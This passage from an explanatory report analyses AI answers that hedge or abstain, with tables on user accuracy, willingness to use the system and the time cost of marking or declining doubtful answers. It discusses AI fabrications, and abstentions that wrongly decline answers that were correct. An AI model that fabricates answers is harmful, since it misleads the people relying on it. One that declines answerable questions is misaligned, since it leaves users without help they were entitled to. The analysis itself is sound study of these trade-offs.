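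| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The first-person hedge made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. They rated it about as trustworthy as the group without hedges did, so they seem to have disliked how it spoke more than they doubted its answers. One participant called the system "very non-committal". The impersonal hedge didn't make people less willing to use the system, but its smaller gain in accuracy could have been chance. A company that judges its assistant by how much people use it would be tempted to drop the first-person hedge, even though it improved accuracy the most.

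The gain in accuracy depends on how often the system was wrong. When half the answers are wrong, relying on them less is likely to help. If 95% had been right, hedges placed in the same way would mostly have led people to rely less on correct answers.

Both studies tested hedged answers, which still give the user something to act on. An outright "I don't know" could put people off more, because it leaves them to do the work themselves, or less, because it never turns out to be false. The time lost is easier to estimate. Suppose a confidence score flags the 200 most doubtful of the 1,000 answers, including 16 of the 20 fabrications. The other four get through in every case and take up 800 minutes.

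| What happens to the 200 doubtful answers | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Released unmarked, and nobody checks | 67 hours |
| Marked as uncertain, and users check all of them | 20 hours |
| Marked as uncertain, and users check a third of them | 51 hours |
| Declined, and users find each answer elsewhere in 5 minutes | 30 hours |
| Declined, and users find each answer elsewhere in 20 minutes | 80 hours |

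(These figures leave out the time it takes to replace a fabrication once a check has found it.)

Marking the answers is the best option only if people respond by checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants reported doing their own internet search after 34% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge, compared with 23% of the unhedged answers in the same group. They clicked on a link in the response only about a third of the time, and Moffatt, too, had the right page one click away. If users check a third of the marked answers, declining is better as long as they can find the answer elsewhere within about 11 minutes.

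A colleague in human resources may well answer a parental leave question that quickly. But if the answers that weren't fabricated were right, 184 of the 200 abstentions would be false, a higher share than the two in three that the simple search system produced on Korean policy reports. The table includes the minutes lost to those abstentions, but not the employees who stop asking after the third one.
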